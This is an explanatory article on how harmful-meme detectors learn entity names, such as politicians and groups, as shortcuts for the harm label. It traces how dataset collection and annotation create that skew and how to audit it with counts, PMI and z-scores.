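# Entity-targeting bias in meme datasets: how detectors learn the name instead of the harm, and how to find and reduce it

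## Harmful-meme detection and how a name can stand in for the harm

An internet meme is typically an image with short text laid over it. Most memes are jokes, but some defame a politician, degrade an ethnic group or spread a conspiracy theory. Platforms carry far too many memes for people to inspect each one, so harmful-meme detection uses machine learning to try to find the harmful ones automatically. A recurring fault in these detectors is that they learn who tends to appear in harmful memes and then classify a new meme by who is in it.

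A detector receives the image and the overlaid text, which optical character recognition (OCR) software usually extracts beforehand. It returns a label, often by producing a probability that the operator compares with a threshold. Most of the work surveyed in *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes* (Sharma, Alam and colleagues, 2022) used a yes-or-no label. Detection is difficult because the meaning often lies in the combination of picture and words. *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, a benchmark from Facebook (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is friendly over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk.

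*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) divides current detectors into two families. Specialist detectors use an encoder such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs, to turn image and text into lists of numbers, then pass those numbers to a small classifier. Generalist detectors are large vision-language models that take the meme together with a written question and generate the answer as text. Developers usually train either kind on memes that annotators have labelled as harmful or not. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the annotators' label. Developers then test the model on memes held back from training. At the end of 2025, *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (Lang, Gao and Zhong) still described existing methods as heavily reliant on large labelled datasets, and proposed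 a way to do without them. *SyRHM* (2026) also skips training on labelled memes and instead gives the model a written definition of hatefulness and has it answer true or false.

### What the label means

"Harmful" is the broadest of the usual terms. In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) apply it to any meme that could harm an individual, an organisation, a community or society, and they count defamation and emotional disturbance as harm. Their dataset, HarMeme, holds 3,544 memes about COVID-19; a later paper renamed it Harm-C. "Hateful" is narrower, and Kiela and colleagues use it to mean an attack on people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. "Offensive" refers to insult and mockery, which need not involve anyone's identity under the definition used in *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025). One meme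 in HarMeme likens American news organisations to China and suggests that they censor. Pramanick and colleagues class it as harmful to those organisations, but neither hateful nor offensive.

Datasets define "harmful", "hateful" and "offensive" differently. Pramanick and colleagues treat hateful and offensive memes as two kinds of harmful meme, whereas *STEMTOX* (2025) reserves "offensive" for memes that contain slurs or derogatory terms but are not hateful or dangerous. In *HarmTrace*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count targeted satire as harmful but exclude general criticism and attacks on criminals or terrorists. A single label can also conflate tone with content. When Herrmann and colleagues re-annotated 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset for each separately, they found that 13% were rude without being intolerant and 6% expressed intolerance in civil language.

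The definition matters for a study of names because it determines who can appear in memes with a positive label. A meme that ridicules a senator as incompetent can be harmful under HarMeme's definition, but it is not hateful under Kiela and colleagues' definition, which excludes attacks on individuals that are not based on a protected characteristic.

### Being in a meme and being attacked by it

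An entity is any person, organisation or group that a meme names or shows. A target is an entity that the meme attacks or harms. Sharma, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *DISARM*, illustrate the difference with a meme about politicians who give government posts to relatives. They label Bill Clinton, Hillary Clinton and the Democrats as targets, and Donald Trump and the White House as harmless references. They also show two memes of the Canadian politician Justin Trudeau, one that accuses him of favouring Muslim killers over Canadians and one that is a mild joke.

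Most training datasets give each meme a single label, which doesn't separate the entities it harms from those it only mentions. For the meme about government posts, the training algorithm receives five entities and the label "harmful", with no indication that Trump and the White House are bystanders. Sharma and colleagues therefore labelled 4,446 meme-entity pairs in a dataset called Ext-Harm-P.

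The distinction is still not trivial for large models. Li and colleagues asked current models for the harm label and, for harmful memes, the target's category and name, the words that mention it, and its place in the image. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled 74.88% of all test memes correctly, but got the label and every target field right for only 47.95% of the harmful ones. The second measure is strict, because one badly placed box in the image makes the whole answer count as wrong. Even so, a correct "harmful" label is weak evidence that the model has identified the target.

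### How a rule about names earns a good score

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, so developers also report other measures. Precision is the share of flagged memes that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful memes that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless memes that it flags. The F1 score combines precision and recall for a class in one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. On HarMeme's test set, a detector that always answers "harmless" reaches an accuracy of about 65% but a macro-F1 of only 39%, which is why Pramanick and colleagues prefer macro-F1.

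Suppose a dataset contains 100 memes about politician A, 80 of them harmful, and 100 about politician B, 20 of them harmful. This uneven spread of an entity across the labels is called entity skew. The rule "A means harmful, B means harmless" ignores everything the memes express, yet it is right for 160 of the 200. Now suppose the detector is used on 100 new memes about each politician, and 30 of each hundred are harmful. The same rule is right for 30 of the memes about A and 70 of those about B, or 50% overall. Always answering "harmless" would be right for 70%.

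| Memes | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, both politicians | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Original mix, A only | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Original mix, B only | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| New mix, both politicians | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New mix, A only | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| New mix, B only | 70% | 0% | 0% |

In both mixes the rule flags every harmless meme about A and misses every harmful meme about B. Changing the mix only makes these errors more common, which lowers macro-F1 from 80% to about 48%. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the original mix, so the rule scores a respectable-looking 80% on it.

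### Why training finds the rule

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. The simplest kind of trainable detector shows why names are so easily learned as shortcuts. It gives each feature of a meme a weight and turns the sum of the weights into a probability, which starts at 50% for every meme. With cross-entropy, the standard loss, the first update to a feature's weight is proportional to half the difference between the number of harmful and harmless memes that contain the feature. For A, that is (80 − 20)/2 = 30. For a particular insult that occurs in ten harmful memes and no harmless ones, it is 5. The weight for A therefore starts to move six times as fast, even though the insult is better evidence of harm.

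Learning the name also reduces the loss substantially. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. A detector that gives every meme a 50% probability of being harmful has a loss of 0.69. One that gives 80% to every meme about A and 20% to every meme about B has a loss of 0.50, without using the captions. Nearly two thirds of the remaining loss comes from the 40 exceptions, the harmless memes about A and the harmful ones about B, so training still has errors to correct. But 40 memes are so few that a large network may reduce the rest of the loss by memorising them, without learning what makes a meme harmful.

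Real detectors are more complicated than a sum of weights, but they show the same preference. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected failures of this kind from vision, language and medicine in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours simple functions. In one case, very similar to that of the politicians, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan, and could then guess fairly well from that system's pneumonia rate. The structure is the same for memes, with an entity in place of the hospital and its share of harmful memes in place of the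 pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets rarely remove the problem, because they usually repeat the same regularities.

Text classifiers had shown the fault with identity terms before anyone described it in memes. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier for toxic comments, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of comments overall. If toxic comments were as common in the training data as in the test set (9.6%), about 58% of the comments with that word were toxic. Dixon and colleagues called the result false positive bias. They explained that the model could in principle use context, but had too few counterexamples to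 produce an error signal that would force it to.

To test that explanation, they added 4,620 presumably non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the affected terms. For comparison, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen passages. On sentences built from templates, the spread of false positive rates across identity terms shrank by about 29% with the chosen passages and grew by about 5% with the random ones. The score on ordinary comments hardly changed. Template sentences are cruder than real comments, but the comparison is good evidence that the skew caused a substantial part of the false alarms.

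### How a name reaches the model

Deleting names from the text would not hide the entity, because a meme can identify it in several forms. Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) built the detector MOMENTA for memes about COVID-19 and US politics, and designed it to use most of these forms. It used OCR to extract the overlaid text and CLIP to encode the full text and the whole image. Separate software cut out faces and foreground objects, and a web-based image service added descriptive tags, including "Joe Biden" and "Republican Party". An image encoder can respond to a party logo or a broadcaster's emblem just as it can to a face.

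These cues raised accuracy on the COVID-19 memes from 74.23% with CLIP alone to 77.65% with CLIP plus faces and objects, and to 78.10% with CLIP plus the tags. Pramanick and colleagues attribute the gain to background context, which is plausible because a reader has to know that a meme shows Biden to understand a joke about him. But a name that appears mostly with one label would also raise the score, and testing on memes from the same collection cannot separate the two explanations.

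Associated words are the hardest cues to remove. "President" and "donald" are, like "trump", among the five most typical words of HarMeme's partially harmful memes, so a detector could still rely on them if the surname were filtered out. Geirhos and colleagues report the same difficulty with an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

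### Skew in the data, shortcut in the model

Entity skew is a property of a dataset that can be measured by counting, while a shortcut shows up only in how a trained model behaves. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction between shortcut opportunities in the data and the decision rule a model learns. In their toy example, the training images show stars only at the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. A fully connected network learns to classify by position, and its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move. A convolutional network trained on the same images would not take this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use. Similarly, a detector trained on skewed data can still interpret captions correctly if the data contain enough exceptions or if earlier training has already taught it to follow what the text expresses.

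Conversely, a model could in principle be biased even when the dataset's counts are balanced. A vision-language model that was never trained on labelled memes may have learned from the web pages in its original training data that a certain politician usually appears beside hostile words, and it would still make that association on a perfectly balanced dataset. A count can also miss the relevant skew, because A's name may be evenly spread over the labels while one unflattering photograph of A occurs only in harmful memes. Counts alone therefore can't establish whether a model is at fault. The case for a shortcut is strongest when both kinds of evidence agree, as with the HarMeme detector that reacted to Donald Trump's face in a harmless meme.

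### When the entity is legitimate evidence

A detector that ignored entities altogether would also make mistakes. Kiela and colleagues do not count attacks on terrorist groups as hateful, but do count a meme that equates such a group with people of some race or ethnicity, so the label depends on who the entity is. They note that detection may require subtle knowledge of the world. Entities of the same kind can also need different labels, since a caption that correctly calls one politician a convicted fraudster would be defamatory if it named a politician with no such conviction.

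An entity is legitimate evidence when it changes what the meme means or how the definition applies to it. A's history of attracting harmful memes does neither. The name rule beats chance as long as the 80/20 mix lasts, so this history is real statistical information, as the rule's defenders usually argue. But the rule doesn't help with the detector's job, which is to tell A's harmless memes from the harmful ones.

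How much damage this does depends on how the model is used. Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias in a model from unfairness in its application. They give the example of a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, people can no longer discuss the subject there. If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, the comments containing "gay" may appear earlier than the rest, which would disadvantage people who wrote about something else.

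## How skewed targets get into a meme collection

Entity skew starts before training, when dataset builders decide where to look for memes, which ones to keep and what to call harmful. They usually search for memes instead of labelling a random sample of posts, and their search terms often contain names.

### Search terms and source pages

To build HarMeme, Pramanick and colleagues mainly used Google Image Search, with terms such as "Wuhan Virus Memes", "Work From Home Memes" and "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes". The search about Trump combines a politician with an accusation, so most of its results probably criticise him. "Work From Home Memes" names nobody and invites jokes about daily life. In the finished dataset, "mask", "trump" and "wear" are the three most typical words of the very harmful memes, while "home" and "work" are among the five most typical words of the harmless ones. The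 lists come from the validation and test memes, only 31 of which are very harmful, so a few memes could change the first list. Still, the match suggests that the search terms partly determined which label a name would appear under. Pramanick and colleagues say they used general keywords about COVID-19 to guard against bias, but the search about Trump doesn't fit that description.

One such search can create skew even if people attack two politicians equally. Suppose 30% of all memes about politician A and 30% of those about politician B are harmful. A team collects 100 typical memes about each, so 30 in each set are harmful. It then searches for an accusation against A and finds another 100 memes about A, 80 of them harmful. Now 110 of its 200 memes about A are harmful, or 55%, compared with 30% for B.

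Rajput, Rai and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Me Not*, used names more evenly. For their Indian Political Memes dataset, they searched for well-known politicians, activists, journalists and political events since India's independence, and downloaded 100 images per keyword, about 5,000 in all. They randomly selected 1,500 for labelling and kept 1,218 after discarding those that were blurred or had no text. The quota stops one name from dominating by number, but it doesn't control the labels, so the results for one politician may be mostly hateful and those for another mostly harmless.

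Teams also take memes directly from social media pages. Pramanick and colleagues used public meme pages on Reddit, Facebook and Instagram for Harm-P, their dataset about US politics. A page for supporters of one party is likely to attack the other party, so the choice of pages can affect both who appears and under which label. HarMeme and Harm-P also filter out non-English memes and memes with cartoons, which probably favours photographs of people who are famous in English-speaking countries.

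MultiOFF, a set of 743 memes about the 2016 US presidential election, began as a list of links on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. In *Multimodal Meme Dataset (MultiOFF) for Identifying Offensive Content in Image and Text*, Suryawanshi, Chakravarthi and colleagues (2020) downloaded the images that were still available. Memes that platforms had already deleted are missing, and they may well include some of the worst attacks.

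### Where the harmless memes come from

A detector learns from the differences between classes, so if a team searches for harmless memes differently from harmful ones, the detector may learn differences in subject as well as in harm. *SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) collected hateful memes for its dataset, MHS, partly with terms for particular groups and events, such as "Islamophobic Memes" and "Holocaust Trivialization Memes". For benign memes, it used terms such as "funny memes" and "viral memes". A search for funny memes is not especially likely to return memes about Muslims or Jews, so a detector could do well by treating any reference to either group as a sign of hate.

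Nandi and colleagues found that hateful memes targeting Muslims were more often explicit, while those targeting Black and Jewish people were often implicit. MHS labels explicit and implicit hate separately, so a detector can also use the targeted group to guess which label applies. The same team built a second dataset that puts hateful and benign text on the same picture, so a detector can't tell them apart from the picture alone.

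An obvious remedy is to use the same search terms to find harmless memes. Pramanick and colleagues did this for Harm-P, with terms such as "Presidential debate memes" and "Election-2020 vote counting memes", and deliberately included harmless memes about the people and groups that the harmful ones attacked. For HarMeme, they had tried to collect only harmful memes, but 65% turned out to be harmless. In Harm-P, 51% are harmless. Neither percentage shows whether the harmless memes feature the same people as the harmful ones.

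The word lists for Harm-P suggest that the remedy worked better for parties than for politicians. "Democratic" is among the five most typical words of both the partially harmful and the harmless memes. But the list for very harmful memes includes "joe" and "trump", and the one for partially harmful memes includes "obama", while the harmless list contains no politician's name. Five words per label is a coarse measure, but the result makes sense because a search for debate memes can return harmless jokes about the event and harmful ones about the candidates. Using the same search terms for both labels therefore doesn't guarantee that the same names appear under both.

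### What counts as harm

HarMeme and Harm-P both count damage to someone's public image as harm, which makes politicians obvious targets. The annotation guidelines state that a harmful meme typically attacks celebrities or well-known organisations. They also cover memes that expose a person's faults through verified claims, so accurate criticism can qualify. *SyRHM* discusses a meme from HarMeme that criticises the Trump administration for delivering COVID-19 test kits late. Its labels are somewhat harmful and targeting an individual. Under this definition, ordinary opposition to whoever holds office can produce many "harmful" labels.

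The target labels reflect this. Of the 1,706 harmful memes in Harm-P with a target label, 963 attack an individual and 536 attack an organisation, together 88%. Four of the five most typical words in the memes about organisations are names of US parties. Only 125 memes, or 7%, attack a community, compared with 26% in HarMeme. The typical words in HarMeme's memes about communities include "china", "chinese" and "wuhan", which again resemble a search term.

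Datasets built on a definition of hate speech skew toward groups rather than politicians. MHS covers nine categories of protected groups, and Nandi and colleagues report that hate against Black people and women is far more common than hate against the rest. MultiOFF covers both politicians and groups, since Suryawanshi and colleagues call a meme offensive if it is intended to damage the social identity of a person or community or to lower their prestige. Their guidelines list personal attacks alongside racial and homophobic abuse, and one of their examples shames supporters of Hillary Clinton.

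Rajput and colleagues used a narrower definition of hate for Indian political memes. They counted a meme as hateful if it contained a sexist or racial insult against a minority, a stereotype or a hateful hashtag. They labeled satire separately, and it became the largest class, with 452 memes against 427 hateful and 339 non-offensive ones. Mockery of a politician therefore need not count as hate, which should weaken the link between politicians' names and the hateful label. They also told annotators not to call a meme hateful because of a single word, however offensive. The hashtag rule conflicts with this instruction, because one insulting hashtag about a religion is enough for the hateful label. The instruction also doesn't prevent a detector from learning a name as a shortcut.

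### Who does the labelling

The eight volunteers who labelled MultiOFF were unfamiliar with US politics, and at first they labelled memes offensive just because the memes hurt their feelings. They also disagreed about sarcasm. Suryawanshi and colleagues responded with new guidelines, including one to choose "offensive" when unsure whether a meme was sarcastic. This probably raised the share of offensive labels for whichever politicians attracted the most sarcasm. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.2–0.3 to 0.4–0.5. In the final round, each meme's label came from a single annotator.

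Annotators who do know the politics bring their own loyalties. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, measured the effect with comments on YouTube news videos instead of memes. They selected 2,310 comments from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC: 1,110 on any topic, 600 with the word "abortion" and 600 with the word "gun". About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. The table shows kappa between the groups' verdicts.

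| Groups | Any topic | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

Republicans and Democrats agreed only modestly overall, and hardly more than by chance on abortion and guns. Everyday disagreement is probably smaller, because nine automatic classifiers had split almost evenly on a third of the study's comments on each topic, compared with about 10% of the full collection. Kappa can also fall close to zero when nearly all comments receive the same label, so the figures for guns don't mean that the parties gave opposite answers. But the study shows that the choice of raters can change a label. For example, a comment demanding prison for Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection was offensive to Republicans but not to Independents.

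Such differences become entity skew when one side outnumbers the other among the annotators. Suppose a dataset has 20 borderline memes about politician A and 20 equally harsh ones about politician B. Annotators who support A may call the memes about A harmful and those about B harmless. In a pilot for the YouTube study, 66% of the 117 raters were Democrats and 23% were Republicans. If a team drew three raters at random from such a pool, Democrats would form the majority about 73% of the time and Republicans about 13%. A majority vote among three people, which decided most labels in HarMeme and Harm-P, would therefore amplify the imbalance. Pramanick and colleagues describe their 15 annotators by profession, sex and age but not by political views, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

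High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out a shared bias either. HarMeme's annotators went from a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.695 after training, but people with the same bias can learn to apply guidelines consistently. For example, Weerasooriya and colleagues asked raters to predict what members of other parties would find offensive (which they call vicarious offence). Democrats' and Independents' predictions about Republicans agreed more with each other (0.49) than with Republicans' own answers (0.37 and 0.35).

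Annotators may now also see a model's suggestions. Li and colleagues showed the annotators of their 2026 dataset candidate answers from a large model. To check the influence of these suggestions, they had annotators label a subset without them, and the ranking of the detectors they were comparing stayed the same. This result supports the ranking, but the suggestions could still have shifted the labels for particular names.

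### How a collection ages

A meme collection reflects the politicians and controversies of the period it covers. MultiOFF covers the 2016 US presidential candidates, while HarMeme and Harm-P cover the pandemic and the 2020 election. Politicians who became prominent later are missing, and the same word can come to refer to someone else. "President", for example, meant Trump for most of 2020, Joe Biden from January 2021 and Trump again from January 2025. Suryawanshi and colleagues, who created MultiOFF, recommended adding memes from other domains to avoid the bias of a single election.

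Developers still use the old collections, often inside newer ones. MemeMind, the dataset from *From Recognition to Reasoning*, merges HarMeme with four other sets into 43,223 memes. Overall, 45% of these are harmful, but the share may differ widely for any one politician. *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context* (2025) reuses 7,094 memes from HarMeme and Harm-P for work on Singapore. It merges the two degrees of harm into one label and leaves out the target categories as too generic. The new dataset therefore keeps the US politicians and their harmful labels but loses the original annotations of who was attacked.

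Defects can also remain in a dataset for years. Searches on several sites often return the same meme, and Pramanick and colleagues removed 1,483 duplicates from the 5,027 memes they had gathered for HarMeme. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* that the original Harm-P still had duplicates across its training, validation and test sets. The dataset's creators later released a corrected version. A detector can memorize the label of a test meme that also appears in the training set, which hides its errors on memes it has not seen.

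Leakage may have a large effect on published scores. *Read as You See* (2025) reports accuracy above 90% for detectors trained on Harm-P and about 65% for GPT-4o-mini without that training. It attributes the gap to labels that are subjective and depend on the target. But on the corrected version of Harm-P, the best of the four trained detectors that Breiteneder and colleagues compared had an F1 score of only 67.5%. The two results are not directly comparable because the detectors and measures differ, but leakage could explain much of the gap.

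For *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 500 new political memes from X between April and July 2025, although their main benchmark still draws on MultiOFF, HarMeme and Harm-P. A vision-language model classified 67.0% of the new memes correctly. Its accuracy rose to 72.6% when it was given written warnings about typical misjudgements, which a larger model had derived from older memes. Some lessons from old memes therefore still apply to new topics. However, the warnings describe ways of misreading a meme, so the test doesn't show how a detector trained directly on the old names and labels would perform.

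### How much of the skew is real

Part of the skew reflects whom people attack. Trump was president when the pandemic began and a candidate in the 2020 election, so almost any collection method would have found many memes about him, a good number of them hostile. A detector for posts from that period needs such examples. A dataset with equally many memes about every politician would misrepresent what moderators had to deal with.

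This argument is stronger for how often an entity appears than for the share of its memes that are harmful. The name shortcut depends on that share, which a team can change by searching for an accusation, looking elsewhere for harmless memes or widening the definition of harm. It is impossible to tell from HarMeme and Harm-P how much of the skew existed before collection, because the memes came from search terms and pages that the team chose. In Indian Political Memes, even how often each entity appears is artificial, because each keyword had the same quota.

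A team could estimate the real part by labelling a random sample of posts from the same platforms and months. If 40% of the memes about a politician are labelled harmful in the sample and 70% in the dataset, the collection method probably added most of the difference. But the comparison would not detect skew from the definition or the annotators, because the same people would apply the same guidelines to both sets. Finding that skew would require a second group of annotators with different political views.

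## Auditing a dataset for skewed targets

An auditor checking for entity skew first extracts the entities from each meme's text and image and merges different names for the same entity. The auditor then counts how many memes feature each entity under each label, in a table with a row for each entity and a column for each label. A statistical test identifies the entities that appear with a label more often than chance would explain. Finally, the auditor trains an entity-only baseline, a classifier whose only input is the list of entities in a meme, to measure how well the entities alone predict the labels.

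Few harmful-meme datasets come with published entity counts. Ext-Harm-P does, so it can serve as a worked example of the calculations and of several ways such counts mislead.

### Finding entities in text and images

The text comes from OCR, and when OCR misreads a name, the entity drops out of the count. Pramanick and colleagues used Google's Vision service for HarMeme and rejected memes with blurry or incomplete text, so their collection is easier to read than raw platform posts. Named-entity recognition (NER) software then marks the names of people, organisations and places in the text. An auditor needs a separate word list for groups without a proper name, such as women or immigrants, because NER tends to overlook them.

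Insults used in place of a name are harder to detect. Li and colleagues describe a meme whose text mentions a man and uses "dishwasher" as a derogatory word for the woman in the picture. Even their model, trained to identify targets, relied on the mention of the man and failed to detect the attack on the woman.

Face recognition compares each face in an image with reference photographs, so it finds only people who are in the reference set. In *Strong men create good memes*, Smirnova and Makhortykh (2026) counted politicians in 404,013 images from 31 Russian far-right Telegram channels. Their software detected a face in only 136,984 of these, about a third, and they dropped the rest. This excluded any meme that names a politician without showing a detectable face. They then used Amazon's celebrity recognition, which did not cover Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, so they had to assemble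 reference pictures of him themselves. Without those pictures, the count would have missed all 1,912 distinct images in which he appears.

The same study found 902 images of the actor Ryan Gosling, nearly as many as of the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev (920). Gosling probably appears mostly as a stock character in reused templates, so a face count shows who is pictured, who may not be the person the meme is about. Party logos and broadcasters' emblems contain no faces, so finding them requires a logo detector or an image-search service.

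A large vision-language model can do all of this at once, but its output also needs checking. Li and colleagues asked models to name the target of harmful memes and scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct name. Two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, scored 73 and 61 out of 100. People who annotated a sample without seeing any model's suggestions scored 80 on a similar measure. The models would probably do better in an audit than these scores suggest, because listing everyone who appears is easier than naming the target.

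Missed entities distort the audit most when the software misses more of them under one label. Suppose politician A appears in 100 harmful and 100 harmless memes. The harmful ones usually print A's name, while the harmless ones often show only a face, so the software finds A in 90 harmful memes and 60 harmless ones. The audit would report that 60% of A's memes are harmful, when the true share is 50%. To detect this, annotators can list the entities by hand in a random sample from each label. If the software found 90% of the hand-listed appearances in the harmful sample and 60% in the harmless one, dividing its counts by 0.9 and 0.6 corrects the error.

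### Merging the names of one entity

Li and colleagues give a usable set of rules for merging entity names. They standardise capitals, punctuation and spacing, then map variants in spelling, number and abbreviation to one form. "Muslim people" and "Muslims" become one entity, as do "LGBTQ people" and "LGBTQ community". They count a group separately from its subgroups, such as women and Black women, or Asian people and Chinese people. They also keep immigrants and refugees distinct. They fixed their list before they evaluated any model. An auditor should likewise fix the list before looking at the labels, because merges chosen afterwards can create or remove skew.

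Ext-Harm-P shows how counts can mislead when different names for the same group aren't merged. Its published lists contain "black" with 7 harmful meme–entity pairs and "african american" with 47 harmless ones. Counted separately, one name seems to signal harm and the other safety. When the two are merged, 7 of the 54 listed pairs are harmful, or 13%, well below the 36% for the whole dataset.

Merging too much is also a mistake. Joe Biden has 333 harmful pairs and 47 harmless ones, while "biden camp" has 162 harmless ones. Combining them would lower the harmful share from 88% to 61%. Sharma and colleagues observe that memes mostly mention the Biden camp to attack Biden or otherwise refer to him. The same meme can therefore harm Biden but not his camp, and a merged row would hide that difference.

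Different names for the same target can also carry different information about the label. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter*, used politicians' tweets to place entities and hashtags on a scale from liberal to conservative. They point out that an entity can be neutral in sentiment and still lean politically. A detector may likewise learn to treat "Wuhan virus" and "COVID-19" differently, even though they refer to the same thing. It helps to count mentions both with names merged, to see whom the memes attack, and in their original wording, to see which cues a detector could use.

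### Counting under both labels

What the counts mean depends on how a team made its harmless examples. To create the training and validation sets of Ext-Harm-P, which consist of meme-entity pairs, Sharma and colleagues took harmful memes from Harm-P and identified the entities each one attacked. For every harmful pair, they added two harmless pairs, using the two entities on their list whose names most resembled the meme's text, excluding those labelled as harmed. For the test set, they extracted entities with the NER program spaCy and a face recogniser, and annotators labelled the pairs by hand.

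| Split | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,206 | 2,412 | 33% |
| Validation | 72 | 144 | 33% |
| Test | 316 | 296 | 52% |
| Total | 1,594 | 2,852 | 36% |

The labels are uncertain. Agreement between the three annotators (kappa) was 0.48 at first and 0.64 after a consolidation round. Random labelling errors move an entity's harmful share towards the middle, but errors that depend on the entity can raise or lower it.

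Sharma and colleagues list the five most frequent individuals, organisations and communities under each label. Only Biden, Donald Trump and Barack Obama appear under both. Every other listed entity is missing one count, which can be no higher than the fifth-highest count for that label and entity type. For example, the Democratic Party has 184 harmful pairs but is not among the five most frequent organisations under the harmless label. The fifth of these has 52 pairs, so the Democratic Party has at most 52 harmless pairs. The next table gives the missing counts as ranges.

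| Entity | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 333 | 47 | 88% |
| Donald Trump | 285 | 106 | 73% |
| Barack Obama | 142 | 94 | 60% |
| Democratic Party | 184 | 0–52 | 78–100% |
| Republican Party | 130 | 0–52 | 71–100% |
| Green Party | 0–5 | 189 | 0–3% |
| Mexicans | 11 | 0–44 | 20–100% |

The first five entities account for 1,074 of the 1,594 harmful pairs (67%). Labeling every pair about Biden, Trump or Obama as harmful would be correct for 760 of those 1,007 pairs (75%), although only 36% of all pairs are harmful.

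Duplicates can distort such counts because people repost some entities more than others. When Smirnova and Makhortykh removed identical copies, the number of images of Vladimir Putin fell by 42%, from 4,772 to 2,783, while Zelensky's fell by 21%, from 2,408 to 1,912. This reduced the ratio of Putin images to Zelensky images from about 2 to about 1.5. Their method detects only exact copies, whereas Li and colleagues also searched for near-duplicates and checked them by hand.

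If the team recorded the search term or source page for each meme, the auditor should make the counts separately for each term or page. If nearly all the harmful memes about a person come from one search, that suggests a problem with how the memes were collected, and the team can then look for other memes about that person.

### Measuring the association

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the size of the skew. It compares the harmful share among an entity's pairs, p, with the harmful share of the whole dataset, p₀:

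PMI = log₂(p / p₀)

For Biden, p is 333/380, or 0.876, and p₀ is 1,594/4,446, or 0.359. The ratio is 2.44, which gives a PMI of about 1.3 bits. A PMI of zero means that the entity's pairs are harmful at the same rate as pairs overall, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. Trump's PMI is 1.0 and Obama's is 0.7.

PMI takes no account of how many examples it rests on. An entity with a single pair that happens to be harmful has a PMI of 1.5 bits, more than Biden's. A z-score corrects for this by dividing the difference between the two shares by the variation to expect from chance, given the entity's n pairs:

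z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For Biden, the difference is 0.518 and the expected variation is 0.0246, so the z-score is about 21. Trump's z-score is 15, Obama's is 8, and that of the entity with the single pair is 1.3. The Democratic Party's z-score must be at least 13, even if it has the maximum of 52 harmless pairs.

An auditor who tests hundreds of entities will find some large z-scores by chance. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Sharma and colleagues mention 246 potential targets. With that many tests and an overall error rate of 1%, a z-score must be above about 4 or below about -4. An entity with 400 pairs passes this threshold once 46% are harmful, but an entity with ten pairs passes only if all ten are. For entities this rare, an exact binomial test is safer than the z-score, which relies on a large-sample approximation.

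The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but one meme can supply several pairs, and many memes reuse the same template. If every image occurred twice, Biden's effective sample would be half as large and the z-score would fall from 21 to 15. Repeatedly resampling whole groups of related memes and recalculating the share each time gives a better estimate of the uncertainty.

### Why a single name should not predict the label

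Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed the z-test for finding artifacts in language datasets in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. For example, the word "amazing" usually occurs in positive film reviews, but a competent reader judges the whole sentence because the word can be negated or sarcastic. On this view, no single word should be associated with a label in a dataset meant to test understanding. With two labels of equal size, p₀ is 0.5. Ext-Harm-P is unbalanced, so the calculation above uses its overall harmful share instead.

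Gardner and colleagues also give a simple model of how collection produces such associations. Suppose half of all memes about politician A are harmful, but the collector discards a fraction r of the harmless ones. The harmful share of the remaining memes is then 1/(2 − r). Discarding half of the harmless memes raises the share from 50% to 67%. Collecting twice as many memes in the same way leaves the share at 67% and only increases the z-score.

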